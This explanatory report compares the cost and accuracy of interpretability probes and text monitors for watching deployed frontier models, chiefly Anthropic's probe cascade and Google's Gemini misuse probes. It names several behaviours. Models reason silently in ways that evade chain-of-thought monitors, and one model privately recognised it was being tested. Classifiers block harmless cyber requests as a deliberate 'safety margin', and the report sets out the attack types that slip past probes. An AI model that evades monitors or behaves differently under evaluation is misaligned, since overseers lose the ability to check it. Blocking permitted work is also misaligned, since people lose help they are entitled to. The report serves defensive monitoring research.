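# Which interpretability tools are cheap enough to run on every deployed frontier model

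## What the tools do and what it costs to run them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model. Its tools read the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and some change those numbers to see the effect. Researchers built most of these tools to understand neural networks, but they have lately turned more towards practical uses. In December 2025 Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to working directly on safety problems. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

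A company might want to check routinely whether a customer is using its model to plan an attack, or whether a model working on its own is about to do something its operator forbade. Whether a tool can do this for all deployed frontier models (the most capable models of the day) depends on what it detects and how much it costs to run, and running costs vary by many orders of magnitude between tools.

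### Inside a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it performs a forward pass, in which the text so far is converted to numbers and passed through a stack of layers. The last layer's output gives a probability for each possible next token. Each layer takes in one list of numbers per token and outputs a new list for each. These lists are the model's activations. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, has 64 layers, and each list holds 5,120 numbers. Activations change with every input and are discarded after the computation unless someone saves them.

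The weights, by contrast, stay the same from one input to the next. They are the parameters the model learned in training, and they determine how each layer transforms what it receives. Developers of closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini keep the weights secret, but anyone can download the weights of an open model.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to make sense of activations, which are just raw numbers until someone interprets them. Researchers can start from a human concept and search the network for something that corresponds to it, or they can take the network apart and then work out what the parts do. Probes take the first approach, and the other four tools below mostly take the second.

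### Five tools

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and outputs a score for one property chosen in advance, such as whether the user is asking for help with a weapon. To train a probe, researchers run the model on examples labeled for that property, save the activations and fit the classifier to them. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2017). Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes pick up correlations. If all the deceptive examples in the training set are about money, a probe trained to detect deception may detect mentions of money instead.

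A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require researchers to choose a concept in advance. It is a separate network that converts a model's activations into a short list of active features, drawn from many thousands or millions, and approximately reconstructs the original activations from that list. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept, whereas single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The features are unlabelled, so a person or another language model has to read the texts that activate a feature and describe what they have in common.

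A transcoder resembles an SAE but approximates a step in the model's computation rather than describing its state at one point. It takes a layer's input and uses a few active features to predict the layer's output. This lets researchers trace how features at one layer give rise to features at the next.

Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects a model's answer. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, say "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", then copies one activation from the Paris run into the Rome run and lets the forward pass continue. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the city. The result is one number for each place tested. A related intervention is to turn a feature up or down. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) report that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option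 questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question included an added sentence suggesting that the user meant harm. Turning down a single feature connected with refusal brought accuracy back to 93%. A probe could have shown that the model registered the harmful intent, but it took an intervention to show which feature was lowering its accuracy.

An attribution graph combines these ideas for a single prompt. It maps which features influenced which others and, through them, the model's output. Researchers need trained transcoders or something similar to draw one, and someone then has to read it.

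The usual alternative to all five tools is a text monitor, a separate language model that reads the monitored model's inputs, reasoning and outputs without access to its activations. To be worth running, an interpretability tool has to be cheaper than a text monitor or catch something the monitor misses.

### The cost ledger

Compute is only part of the price of a check. Five entries cover most of what matters:

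| Entry | What it counts | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up compute | Running the model to collect activations; training the probe, SAE or transcoder | Once per model version |
| Running compute | Arithmetic per token or per prompt checked | Every time the check runs |
| Labelled data | Examples with and without the property | Once per property, and again when the traffic changes |
| Human or agent time | Naming features, reading graphs, following up alarms | Per alarm or per investigation |
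| Access | Text only, activations, or full weights | Before anything else can start |

Set-up compute recurs with new model versions because their weights are different, and a tool fitted to the old activations may no longer work. For probes, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the set-up compute goes into generating the model's completions, which happens once for each pair of model and dataset. Researchers can then reuse the stored activations, so later probes take far less compute than the first. Running a probe can require memory as well as compute, which matters to a company whose chips are already full. *GateWatch* (2026), a study of monitors on Google's Gemma-2-9B, compares probes by memory use as well as accuracy.

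Access to a model's activations or weights is called white-box access. Developers have it for their own models, and hosting companies have it for the open models they serve. Outside auditors of closed models usually have to negotiate for it.

### Counting the compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A forward pass takes about 2*N* FLOPs per token, where *N* is the number of active parameters, because nearly every active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on any one token, so only those count toward *N*. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 30 billion at a time takes about 60 billion FLOPs per token, while a model that used them all would take about two trillion.

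For Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters, all of them active, the sum is

2 × 32 billion = 64 billion FLOPs per token,

and a reply of 500 tokens costs about 32 trillion. The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, and it ignores the time that chips spend moving data around. It is good enough for comparing tools that differ by factors of a thousand. For closed models *N* is usually secret, so an outsider can state the cost of a check only as a fraction or multiple of a forward pass.

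The same rule prices a text monitor, as Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, apply it. One of their monitors, Qwen3Guard, has 4 billion parameters and so costs about 8 billion FLOPs for each token it reads, an eighth of what Qwen2.5-32B spends on producing one. For users who buy the monitor as a service, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives the bill in money:

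cost = input price × tokens read + output price × samples × tokens written.

Prices differ about tenfold between small and large models. Cost also depends on the number of samples, because some monitors judge the same text several times and average the scores. It depends too on how often a monitor rereads earlier messages. In a 20-message conversation, a monitor that reads each message once processes 20 messages, while one that rereads the whole conversation after every message processes 210.

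A linear probe at one layer of Qwen2.5-32B needs one multiplication and one addition for each of 5,120 numbers, or about 10,000 FLOPs per token. That is roughly a six-millionth of the forward pass, but it is the total added compute only for someone who is already running the model and can access its activations. Someone who has only a transcript must first run the text through the model again, at 64 billion FLOPs per token, which brings the probe's total to eight times the compute of the 4-billion-parameter text monitor.

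### Runtime and pre-deployment budgets

A runtime check works on live user traffic, so its cost grows with the number of tokens served. A pre-deployment check works on a finished or nearly finished model before its release. Its cost is incurred once per release and depends on how many prompts the testers choose to run.

A tool that is too expensive to run on live traffic can still be a minor item in the budget of a release. Suppose a company serves a trillion tokens a day from a model the size of Qwen2.5-32B. Serving them takes 6.4 × 10²² FLOPs, so a runtime check that adds 1% to each forward pass adds 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs a day. A tool that needs a thousand forward passes for each token it examines would multiply the computing bill about a thousandfold on live traffic, and no company would pay that. Running the same tool on a test set of ten million tokens takes 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, as much as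 the runtime check uses in a day.

Audits and runtime checks also differ sharply in how much human time is available. An audit team can spend days on one strange transcript, but nobody can do that for live traffic. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) cites a researcher's finding, from an investigation of a break-in by an OpenAI model, that AI agents generate too much activity for people to monitor realistically without more AI. Runtime checks meant to stop a harmful action also have to raise an alarm before the action happens.

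A cheap pre-deployment check still covers only the situations that testers thought to create, and a model may recognise them as tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports this second problem from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's tool, which translates activations into sentences, revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Live traffic is harder to mistake for a test, which is one reason to run checks both before deployment and on live traffic.

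### Misses and false alarms

A detector outputs a score, and its operator sets a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. The detection rate is the share of real cases that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Guan and colleagues measured both rates for probes and text monitors on replies from Qwen2.5-32B. They set each threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 1% on one set of replies and then tested it on another. The last two columns of the table apply their results to a million replies of which 100 are harmful, a proportion chosen only for illustration.

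| Monitor | FLOPs per token | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real cases among alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on averaged activations | about 10,000 | 89.6% | 3.9% | 39,000 | 1 in 440 |
| Fine-tuned text monitor, 7 billion parameters | about 14 billion | 92.8% | 0.2% | 2,000 | 1 in 23 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | about 8 billion | 95.1% | 2.1% | 21,000 | 1 in 220 |

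The probe raises far more false alarms than the fine-tuned monitor, although the detection rates are close and would favor the probe on their own. When harmful replies are rare, even a small error rate on harmless ones produces many more false alarms than real detections. At five minutes each, people would need about 3,250 hours to review the probe's false alarms and about 170 hours to review the fine-tuned monitor's. The thresholds were also unreliable on new replies, where the probe's false-alarm rate was nearly four times its target. Live traffic may well differ more from the calibration data than the researchers' test set did.

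The usual remedy is a cascade, in which a cheap detector checks every reply and passes suspicious ones to a more expensive detector. With the averaging probe as the first stage, the escalation rate, or share of replies passed on to a text monitor, would be about 3.9%. If that monitor is Qwen3Guard, the second stage adds only about 0.5% to the cost of generating the replies. The number of false alarms that remain depends on whether the two detectors err on the same replies. The ten harmful replies that the probe missed never reach the second stage. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a cascade of this kind that OpenAI uses on its internal traffic, with activation probes first, then AI reviewers and investigators, and finally people.

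Probes did better when Guan and colleagues scored replies as they unfolded. A probe on a rolling window of activations caught 91.3% of the harmful replies and flagged 1.7% of the safe ones. The fine-tuned text monitor, despite its accuracy on complete replies, caught only 57.5% and flagged 16.3% of the safe ones. Qwen3Guard, designed for this kind of use, caught 94.8% and flagged 5.8%. So the better tool depends partly on whether the operator wants to interrupt a reply or review it afterwards.

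All these figures concern harm that is visible in the reply, which is the best case for a text monitor.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and text monitors have relied heavily on this chain of thought. In July 2025 Mikulik and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended watching it for signs of intent to misbehave and warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. As late as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the models' poor control over their written reasoning as a reassuring limitation.

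Later reports are less reassuring. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same ability with mathematics problems. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed at most about six minutes' worth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better base models reason better without writing, and that reinforcement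 learning (training by reward) can increase a model's control over what it does write.

The fact that a model can reason silently does not show that it does so to hide anything, and Pachocki and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies. In AISI's tests, the models left things out of their reasoning because the testers told them to, and they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. But a text monitor loses evidence whenever a model stops writing down its reasoning, whatever the cause. Lindsey concludes that developers more urgently need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

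Such monitors may not catch what the text leaves out, because a probe for hidden intent needs labelled examples of it, and those are much harder to collect than examples of harmful replies. Activations may not stay readable either. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, lists activations among five sources of evidence about AI systems and describes ways each could degrade.

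## Anthropic's probes on Claude traffic

Google runs misuse probes in Gemini, but Anthropic has published the fullest account of probes on live traffic. The account covers requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for which a developer can generate labelled examples. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse these requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the training. The most dangerous are universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any question in a domain, because making a weapon takes many steps and an attacker without expertise needs good answers about most of them.

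Anthropic's first defence was a pair of text monitors, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). One language model reads the user's input, another reads Claude's output as it appears, and either can block the exchange. On a test set of jailbreaks aimed at chemical-weapons questions, the monitors cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. They added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is a lot for a check on one kind of misuse, even though Anthropic had built both from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

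The training data came from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is and isn't allowed. A model without refusal training wrote questions and answers to fit each rule. Automated rewriting then translated them, rephrased them and put them into known jailbreak formats. Text generated this way is already labelled, and the later probes were trained on the same kind of data.

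### The 2025 study of cheap monitors

A separate text monitor repeats much of the processing that the model it guards has already done. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng et al., 2025) tested two ways of reusing that work. One was a linear probe, and the other was a retrained copy of the model's last layer, which took the activations from the layer below and judged whether the prompt was harmful. Both were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about bioweapons. They judged only prompts, which make up most of the tokens a company processes.

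The retrained layer did slightly better than a separate monitor that used about 25% as much compute as the guarded model. The best linear probes matched a monitor that used about 2%. The researchers gave illustrative figures for the compute their own methods use, 4.25% for the layer and 0.1% for the probe, because the true values would reveal the model's architecture.

The probe's performance depended heavily on how it combined information across a prompt. A probe on the average of all activations did worse than the smallest text monitor in the study, because one dangerous sentence in a long prompt barely changes the average. A better version scored every token, kept a running average in which the newest score counted for half, and reported the highest value the average reached.

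The researchers also put the probe at the front of a cascade, with a full-size monitor behind it. They computed the cost as

total cost = cost of first stage + *f* × cost of second stage,

where *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. Harmful prompts are so rare in real traffic that the formula ignores them. The cascade cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. But nobody had yet attacked the probes. The human attack prompts in the test set came from people trying to beat other monitors, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might hold up worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model being attacked.

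### How the probe scores a token

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced the production system in January. The first change was to merge the two text monitors into one that checks the question and answer together, because an answer can look innocent without its question. The merged monitor was harder to beat than the pair, but it used 50% more compute. Much of the rest of the paper is about reducing that compute, and the linear probe accounts for the last large reduction.

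At each token *t* the probe computes

*p*ₜ = σ(*W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*).

Here *ψ*ₜ is a list made by joining the activations from every layer at that token. *W* is an equally long list of learned weights, and *b* is a single learned number. The sum inside the brackets, called a logit and written *z*ₜ, is positive when the evidence points towards harm. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50%, 3 becomes about 95% and −3 about 5%.

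Many probes use only one layer of a model. Cunningham and colleagues tried different numbers of layers on Claude Sonnet 4, and the probe always did worse with fewer. They tested the version that used every layer on roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (paid attempts to break the system), with the threshold set so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe nearly matched a text monitor fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat another monitor about a third the size, but it flagged more harmless science questions than either.

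A single odd token can produce a high logit in a harmless text. To prevent false alarms of this kind, the researchers trained the probe on the average of the last 16 logits:

z̄ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8. Without smoothing, that one token would give a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average logit across all 16 is −1.4, which gives a probability of about 20%. A 16-token window was close to the best in their tests, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. On live traffic, they replaced the window with a running average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

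### Why streaming needs a different loss

Users see Claude's reply as the model produces it, so the probe has to score replies that are still incomplete. The training labels, though, apply to whole exchanges. If two replies open with the same paragraph but only the first goes on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary training labels every token of the first as harmful and every token of the second as harmless. The probe can then do no better than assign the shared paragraph a 50% probability of harm, even though nothing in it is harmful.

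Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by changing the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Their version gives more weight to tokens that the probe already scores as harmful:

loss = Σₜ *w*ₜ × BCE(*y*, σ(z̄ₜ)), with *w*ₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong probability. It equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The weights *w*ₜ add up to 1, and the constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much more weight high scores get.

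For example, if an exchange has only two positions, with smoothed logits of −3 and 3, their weights are 0.0025 and 0.9975. The penalties are as follows.

| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.55 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.55 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, a low score at the start and a high one later is correct, and the new loss hardly penalises it. If the exchange is harmless, the high second score is a false alarm that would have cut off the reply, and the penalty nearly doubles. With equal weights, the penalty would be the same in both cases. In the researchers' tests, smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them reduced it most.

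### Counting the probe's operations

A linear probe on all layers of a model takes 2*Ld* FLOPs per token, where *L* is the number of layers and *d* is the number of values per layer for each token. Claude's dimensions are secret, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated the figure for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They used *L* = 46 and *d* = 4,096, which gives about 377,000 FLOPs per token.

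Those are not the dimensions of Gemma 3 27B. The architecture printed by Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, a post on Google's developer blog, has 62 layers with 5,376 numbers each, and so

2 × 62 × 5,376 = 666,624 FLOPs per token.

The 46-layer figure may come from the previous generation of Gemma. Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face, though its width is 4,608.

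The paper's other figure is about right. The paper estimates that a forward pass of the smaller Gemma 3 4B, which stands in for a small text monitor, takes about 8 billion FLOPs per token. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3.88 billion parameters for that model without its image encoder, which gives 7.8 billion FLOPs at two FLOPs per parameter.

| Computation | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|
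| Probe, with the paper's dimensions | 376,832 |
| Probe, with the published dimensions | 666,624 |
| Forward pass of Gemma 3 4B as a text monitor | about 7.8 billion |
| Forward pass of Gemma 3 27B, the monitored model | about 54 billion |

The correction nearly doubles the estimate of the probe's compute, but the argument still holds. The text monitor uses almost 12,000 times as much compute as the probe, not the roughly 21,000 times that the paper's figures imply. The probe adds about one part in 81,000 to the compute for the monitored model's forward pass.

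A probe's share of the compute is even smaller in larger models. In a standard model that uses all its parameters on every token, the compute for a forward pass grows roughly with *L* × *d*², while the probe's grows with *L* × *d*, so doubling the width halves the probe's share. The share is larger in mixture-of-experts models, but still tiny.

Reading every layer makes a probe awkward to train because the activations take up so much space. For a model shaped like Gemma 3 27B, the activations for one token fill about 670 kilobytes at two bytes per number, and those for an exchange of 20,000 tokens fill 13 gigabytes. Reusing saved activations can reduce the compute needed for later probes, but it is no longer attractive at that size. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to run the model again during training than to move saved activations in and out of storage. They offset some of the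 extra compute by training several versions of the probe at once on the same fresh activations.

### The cascade on live traffic

The production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its probe reads that model's activations. The probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text monitor fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. That happened to about 5.5% of traffic. For these exchanges the system combines the two logits:

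*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_monitor.

If the probe gives 2 and the monitor gives −4, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, which corresponds to a probability of harm of about 33%. The monitor's score outweighs the probe's, but the probe's score still raises the probability.

The cascade keeps the probe's score even after the better detector has run, which helps because the two make different mistakes. The probe and the Haiku monitor ranked the red-teaming exchanges less similarly than two text monitors did, although all of them were trained on similar data. Averaging the probe with the Haiku monitor also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text monitors, even though the probe uses far less compute than either text monitor.

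About 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges reach the second stage, and about 50 end in a refusal. The system can tolerate false positives in nearly all of the probe's escalations, because escalation alone does not block an exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The third was an intermediate design, a cascade that used a small text monitor where the current design uses a probe. The third column below is each system's relative compute multiplied by the 23.7% compute overhead that Sharma and colleagues measured for the first pair of monitors.

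| System | Compute relative to the earlier pair | Implied addition to the guarded model's compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output monitors | 100 | 23.7% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One monitor reading both sides | 150 | 35.6% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text monitors | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
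| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the work, puts the added compute at roughly 1%. This agrees only loosely with the 0.8% in the table because the two baselines differ. The system that added 23.7% to compute used two monitors built from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The "earlier pair" in the table used a smaller model to read the output, and it guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7.

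The 1% figure is also calculated for Claude Opus 4 traffic. A second stage uses the same compute per token whichever model it guards, so its relative overhead is higher when the guarded model takes less compute to run. Sonnet models are lighter than Opus models, so the overhead on Sonnet 4.5 may well be above 1%, though it would have to be many times higher to approach the original 23.7%.

### Where the remaining cost lies

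Almost all of that remaining cost comes from the Haiku monitor. The cascade of two text monitors supplies the numbers needed to check this. Its total was 27.8 on the table's scale, its first stage took about 77% of that, and its second stage processed about 10% of traffic. The second stage therefore cost

27.8 × 0.23 = 6.4

for a tenth of the traffic, or about 64 if it had processed everything. The new system uses the same kind of second stage on 5.5% of traffic:

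64 × 0.055 = 3.5.

This equals the new system's entire reported compute, leaving no visible share for the probe. The inputs are rounded, so the exact match is partly luck. The paper also reports that the newer monitor used a third as much compute as the older one that read both sides, which would put the second stage nearer to 2.8. Either way, the probe's share is small, and the operation count above suggests it is far too small to appear in figures with one decimal place.

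Anthropic would therefore gain almost nothing from a probe that used less compute. A better probe that used ten times as much would barely increase the total overhead, and would reduce it if it escalated fewer exchanges. Halving the escalation rate would roughly halve the overhead.

The escalation rate also explains the larger saving the paper reports on red-teaming data, where the cascade stopped more attacks than the Haiku monitor alone while using a hundredth of the compute. At 5.5% escalation, the cascade reduces compute about eighteenfold, which is a better estimate of what a company would save on real traffic.

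### A month of traffic and 1,700 hours of attacks

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring live traffic while the existing safeguards remained in force. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. Compared with the version of the earlier pair in the table, which refused 0.073%, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the new one. Most of the improvement in refusals came before the probe, and the probe added the eightfold cut in compute.

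Anthropic's summary also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper measured the share of all queries flagged. Nobody sorted the month's traffic into harmful and harmless. If dangerous requests are very rare, the two rates are almost the same. The trial cannot show how many dangerous requests passed unflagged, which is the number that matters most for safety. The only evidence on that comes from red-teaming.

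Anthropic offered bounties of up to $35,000 to people who could get detailed answers to eight CBRN questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants found one such vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, and it took 30 hours to find. No attack reached that level of detail on all eight questions.

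One success is too few to rank the systems with confidence. At the rate found for the earlier pair, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the rate for the cascade of text monitors, that chance would have been close to 50%. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but attackers learn as they go. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and the rewards between campaigns. The data support the modest conclusion that replacing a text monitor with a probe at the first stage did not noticeably weaken the defence.

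A bounty programme is a limited test of a defence. For the cascade of text monitors, no participant found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and much effort. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* described an automated red-teaming system that the company had run against three generations of its production biology classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human submission on all 24 combinations of question and classifier, in one or two days instead of weeks or months. Hours of human effort are now a poor measure of how long such a defence would hold against an attacker with similar tools.

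Anthropic argues that internal activations are harder to manipulate than outputs, but the 2025 study raised the possibility that probes would be easier to beat. The red-teaming cannot resolve this disagreement because it tested the whole cascade, not the probe alone.

### How far the result carries

This method suits CBRN weapons because few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed production steps, so a constitution can define harmful requests fairly clearly. Anthropic has extended the approach to hacking, where harmful and legitimate requests are harder to tell apart. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was adding probes to flag cyber misuse in real time, and Cyber Security News reported that six were introduced with Claude Opus 4.6.

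Cyber requests are difficult to classify because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. In a post on the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic explains that it deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a "safety margin", and that it made the margin wider for this model than for earlier ones. The operator of a cyber probe should therefore expect a refusal rate above 0.05%, regardless of how much compute the probe uses.

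A second advantage is that labels are easy to get, which is not true of other problems. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of their synthetic exchanges and found that using more did not help. The labels were scores from a text monitor built on Claude Sonnet 4, though labels taken directly from the synthetic data worked about as well. In effect, the probe learned to reproduce a capable text monitor's judgement with a tiny fraction of the compute. No comparable monitor exists to label a model's concealed intentions.

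Anthropic can reuse the labels when it releases a new model because they describe the text, not any model's activations. Fitting the new probe takes little work compared with writing the rules, generating the data and paying people to attack the result. An outside group could use the same method on an open model, but to use it on Claude, the group would need access to activations at every layer.

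Nearly all the performance figures are Anthropic's own. The company chose the attack set, ran the graders, measured the traffic and reported compute relative to a system whose absolute compute use it does not disclose. Cunningham and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but its reviewers could not rerun a month of Claude traffic. Outsiders have tested the system's robustness to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the nonprofit FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system.

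From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which summarises a disclosure in the company's August 2026 risk report. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging, so no alarm could reveal the gap. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every human message from the period, and staff read the suspicious transcripts that could not be attributed to its own teams or red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that other gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

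## Google's misuse probes in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes, which flag prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks.

Each probe uses the activations from a single layer halfway through the model. Most designs first pass each token's activations through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units. In a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, that takes about 1.1 million FLOPs per token, roughly a fifty-thousandth of the forward pass. Running the probes therefore took little compute, but probes trained on one kind of prompt failed on other kinds that a deployed model receives, a problem known as distribution shift.

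### Short attacks in long prompts

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories. Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on such prompts by placing short requests before, after or between public code repositories. The harmless versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe trained on short prompts missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

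Training on long prompts fixes this, but it cost the researchers 22 times as much as training on short ones. At the width of Gemma 3 27B, one layer's activations for a single 900,000-token prompt fill about 10 gigabytes. A training set of such prompts does not fit in the chips' memory, so the researchers had to move data in and out continually. They therefore looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

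The solution was in pooling, the step that combines the scores of all tokens into one. In the formulas below, *v*ⱼ is the score of token *j*, *a*ⱼ is a second learned number that determines how much attention the token gets, and *n* is the number of tokens. The last three columns use invented numbers. Harmless tokens score −1 and have an *a* of 0, harmful tokens score 10 and have an *a* of 5, and a pooled score above zero raises an alarm. The odd token in the last column is harmless and has an *a* of 0, but scores 8.

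| Pooling | Formula | 100 harmful tokens in 1,000 | 100 harmful tokens in 900,000 | One odd token in 900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Σ *v*ⱼ / *n* | 0.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention | Σ exp(*a*ⱼ)*v*ⱼ / Σ exp(*a*ⱼ) | 9.4 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| MultiMax | highest *v*ⱼ | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Rolling attention | highest attention average over any 10 consecutive tokens | 10 | 10 | −0.1 |

Attention pooling gives each harmful token about 148 times the weight of a harmless one. In the short prompt the harmful passage gets 94% of the total weight, but in the long prompt it gets only 1.6%, because so many harmless tokens share the rest. MultiMax avoids this dilution by keeping only the highest score. The drawback is that a long prompt gives it many more chances to meet an odd token. Rolling attention keeps the maximum but takes it over short windows, so one token has less influence. (The real probes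 run several copies of each formula in parallel, with different learned weights, and add up the results.)

### Error rates under each shift

Kramár and colleagues also tested three shifts unrelated to length. In multi-turn attacks, a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious over several messages. The jailbreak set applies published tricks to known attacks. For the disguised attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, and an automated grader checked that they still drew harmful answers. The table gives false-alarm rates in its first two columns of figures and the share of attacks missed in the rest.

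| Detector | Ordinary short prompts | Ordinary long prompts | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Jailbreaks | Disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
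| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Rolling attention, which the researchers selected for further experiments, nearly solves the long-prompt problem without any long training data. It helps much less with the other shifts, missing a quarter of multi-turn attacks and more than two fifths of disguised ones. Better pooling can stop a harmful passage from being diluted, but it cannot help if the probe never learned to recognise the passage as harmful. The probe needs more varied examples to learn that, and its training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks.

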